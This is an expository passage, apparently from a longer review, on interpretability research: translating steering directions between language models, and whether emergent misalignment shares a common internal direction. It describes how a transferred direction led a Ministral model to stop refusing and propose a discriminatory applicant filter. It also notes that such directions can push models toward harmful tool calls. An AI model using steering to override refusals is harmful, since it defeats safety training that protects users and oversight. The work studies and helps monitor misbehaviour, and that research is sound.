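Researchers can also link models more directly than through numbers, by taking a vector that changes behaviour in one model and translating it into another model's space. They usually find this vector, called a steering vector or a direction, by subtraction, for example by subtracting a model's average vector for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. Adding the direction to the model's internal vectors as it runs makes the associated behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely.

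CKA can miss differences that change a model's behavior. Steering a model by adding the same vector to the representation of every input is a constant shift, which CKA ignores. At the layer where a researcher adds the vector, the model and its steered copy therefore have a CKA of exactly 1, even if the original refuses a request and the steered copy carries it out. Their CKA may be lower at later layers. A difference in values between two models could also be a constant shift.

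To translate a direction from model A to model B, a researcher gives both models the same texts and fits a matrix M and an offset b so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' vectors for the same text. A direction is a difference between two vectors, so the offset cancels, and the translated direction is M times the original. The matched texts make this an easier task than vec2vec's. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that a probe, which reads how strongly a concept is present, needs a different rule based on the map from B back to A. It also cautions that the procedure tests what a direction does in the second model, which is not the same as showing that the two representations are identical.

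In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) translated directions for harmful actions from smaller models to larger ones in the same family, such as from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B version. They fitted the map between models without using harmful requests. They credit Oozeer and colleagues (2025), among others, with showing that learned maps can carry more general safety interventions from small models to large ones. In one case, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model refused a user's request to exclude job applicants who had attended public school or lived in poor neighbourhoods. When a direction translated from the 8-billion-parameter version was added, the model proposed a tool call that would apply the filter. Bonás and colleagues still had to tune the direction's layer and strength on the larger model, and models in one family usually share much of their data and training.

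Transfer between model families is more informative. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) described each direction by how closely it pointed toward a model's vectors for 300 fixed prompts, so that the 300 coordinates have the same meaning in every model. They found directions for ten behaviours or topics, including refusal, toxicity and mathematics, and averaged each one over several models. They then converted the average into a direction in a new model's space, using only that model's vectors for the 300 prompts.

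Directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma. When tested on one of the four, a classifier trained on the others assigned prompts to the correct one of ten categories 83% of the time. Adding the translated refusal direction raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points. So 300 prompts can be enough to transfer a behaviour between some model families, without any examples of that behaviour from the new model.

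The 0.79 probably overstates how much the models agree about behaviour. Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that made the families look most alike. Several directions also contrast quite different kinds of text. The toxicity direction is the difference between toxic web comments and news stories, so models could agree on it because they can all tell comments from news. The refusal direction has less of this problem because its harmful and harmless requests come from one collection.

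But even the refusal direction doesn't establish that models share a value. It represents a property of the request, namely whether it is harmful. Adding it makes a model refuse because the developer had already trained that model to refuse harmful requests. In a model without that training, adding the same direction might make a request look more harmful but not change whether the model helps. Kim and Han tested only instruction-tuned models, so the results could reflect either a shared concept of harm or a shared habit of refusing.

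### Whether broad misbehaviour has a common direction

A model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples can start to misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models to write insecure code. Other researchers have produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. If many models misbehaved through the same internal direction, a value, or at least a disposition, would have a common location and be much easier to monitor.

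Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that similar representations carried similar values among fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that directions from models trained on different harmful data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and that removing one model's direction from another reduced the second model's misbehaviour.

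In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) also looked for shared components. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on medical, financial and sports data. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between words, by how far each pushed the model toward misbehaving. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring each copy's top five heads to their original state reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Restoring random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, although each model answered every prompt 16 times.

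These copies all started from the same trained weights, so they aren't independently trained. Each kind of harmful data may have triggered the same mechanism for bad behaviour, one that already existed in the original model. Even within one model, the common direction depends on the format of the harmful data. Li, Dai and colleagues compared directions from 32-billion-parameter Olmo and Qwen models, and in some cases rewrote the training data as programming exercises while keeping the content.

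| Base model | Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The format of the data seems to matter more than how harmful they are. By cosine similarity, the direction from the model trained on bad medical advice is closer to the direction from a model trained to express an unusual fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos than to the one from a model trained on a rewritten version of the same advice. The code-format models also misbehaved less, so their directions may be noisier, which would lower the cosines. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced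 its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.28%. Noise is a less natural explanation for this result. A safety team that relied on one universal direction could therefore make a model more misaligned.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether an activation direction carries over between model families. He trained small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code, then counted how many of each model's answers to 115 non-programming questions contained stray code or insecure programming patterns. Subtracting a model's own direction lowered this count by 21 to 51. Subtracting random directions of the same size had almost no effect in three of the models, and Gemma was a borderline case.

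In six of the twelve possible pairings, directions that Syed translated from another family removed 13 to 46 of the bad answers. Random directions of the same size did about as well this time, so the result is not good evidence for a shared direction. The translated directions may simply have been larger, and a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a model's output.

Syed's result doesn't rule out a shared direction either. He fitted each map on only 115 prompts, fewer than the 300 that Kim and Han used, and his models have at most 3 billion parameters. Counting stray code is also a crude way to measure misalignment. He mentions an encouraging result by Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), who used a more flexible method to transfer sycophancy between Llama and Qwen, but they did not run the same controls. So far, there is good evidence that similar fine-tunes of one model share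 a direction, but not that models from different families do.

### From a shared concept to a chosen value

Shared concepts make some work on values easier. A detector for harmful requests, built on several models, can be adapted to a new one using a few hundred ordinary prompts. A researcher can sometimes translate a steering vector from one model to another without collecting examples of bad behaviour from the new model. Training probably becomes easier too, because a developer who wants a model to favour honesty doesn't have to teach it what honesty is. None of these experiments measured how much less training is needed.

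The same concepts would help a developer who wanted the opposite. Bonás and colleagues could use one direction to push a model toward harmful tool calls or away from them, depending on whether they added or subtracted it. One short instruction could make a copy of Qwen love cats or wolves, without changing its weights or what it knew about either animal. In these cases the model already had the concept, and something else determined how the model used it.

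Among the models that companies release, those with similar concepts could still tend to have similar values. To test this, researchers would need to score many pairs of models on how similar their representations are and how similar their choices are, then compare pairs whose post-training was equally similar. Otherwise, a correlation might arise only because developers who use the same data also reward the same answers. Another test could start with two base models from different families that represent honesty in nearly the same way. Researchers would train one to favour honesty over kindness and the other to do the reverse, using equal amounts of data. If both learned equally quickly and their concepts of honesty still matched afterwards, similar representations would be a poor guide to whether the models would make the same choice when honesty and kindness conflict, such as when a user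 asks about a bad novel.
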